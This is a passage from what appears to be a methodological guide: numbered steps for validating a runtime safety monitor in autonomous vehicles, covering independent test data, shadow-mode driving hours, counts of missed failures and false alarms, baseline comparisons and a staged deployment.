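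2. Choose the threshold and the response on development data, then fix them and hand the monitor to independent testers with data the developers have never seen. Hodge and colleagues describe the same separation for verifying safety-critical networks.
3. Run the monitor in shadow mode for 4,740 hours of ordinary driving, spread across seasons, road types and times of day. Allow one false alarm, and report the hours for each situation separately.
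4. Assemble 93 harmful failures and allow one miss. Take them from recorded near misses, test tracks and an independent simulator, and leave out any that an algorithm created by maximising the error the monitor reads. The miss rate then applies to this mix of failures, so publish the mix too.
5. Count an alarm as a hit only if its lead time is positive, including the wait for forecast errors and the time the response takes.
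6. Add harmless oddities, such as a car swerving behind a concrete barrier, and count any alarm they cause as false.
7. Run a simple rival, such as time to collision, on the same cases. If it does as well, the more complex monitor isn't worth its cost.
8. Run each simulated scenario three times: with the monitor, without it, and with the same number of alarms at random moments. The random alarms show how much of any benefit comes merely from driving more slowly. Record trip times and rear-end collisions as well as the conflicts the monitor was meant to prevent.
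9. Let the monitor control the vehicle on a few roads, with slowing down as the only response, and allow stronger responses only after the milder one has proved safe. Restart the counts whenever an update changes the predictor, the planner or the monitor, unless the developers can show that the old results still apply.
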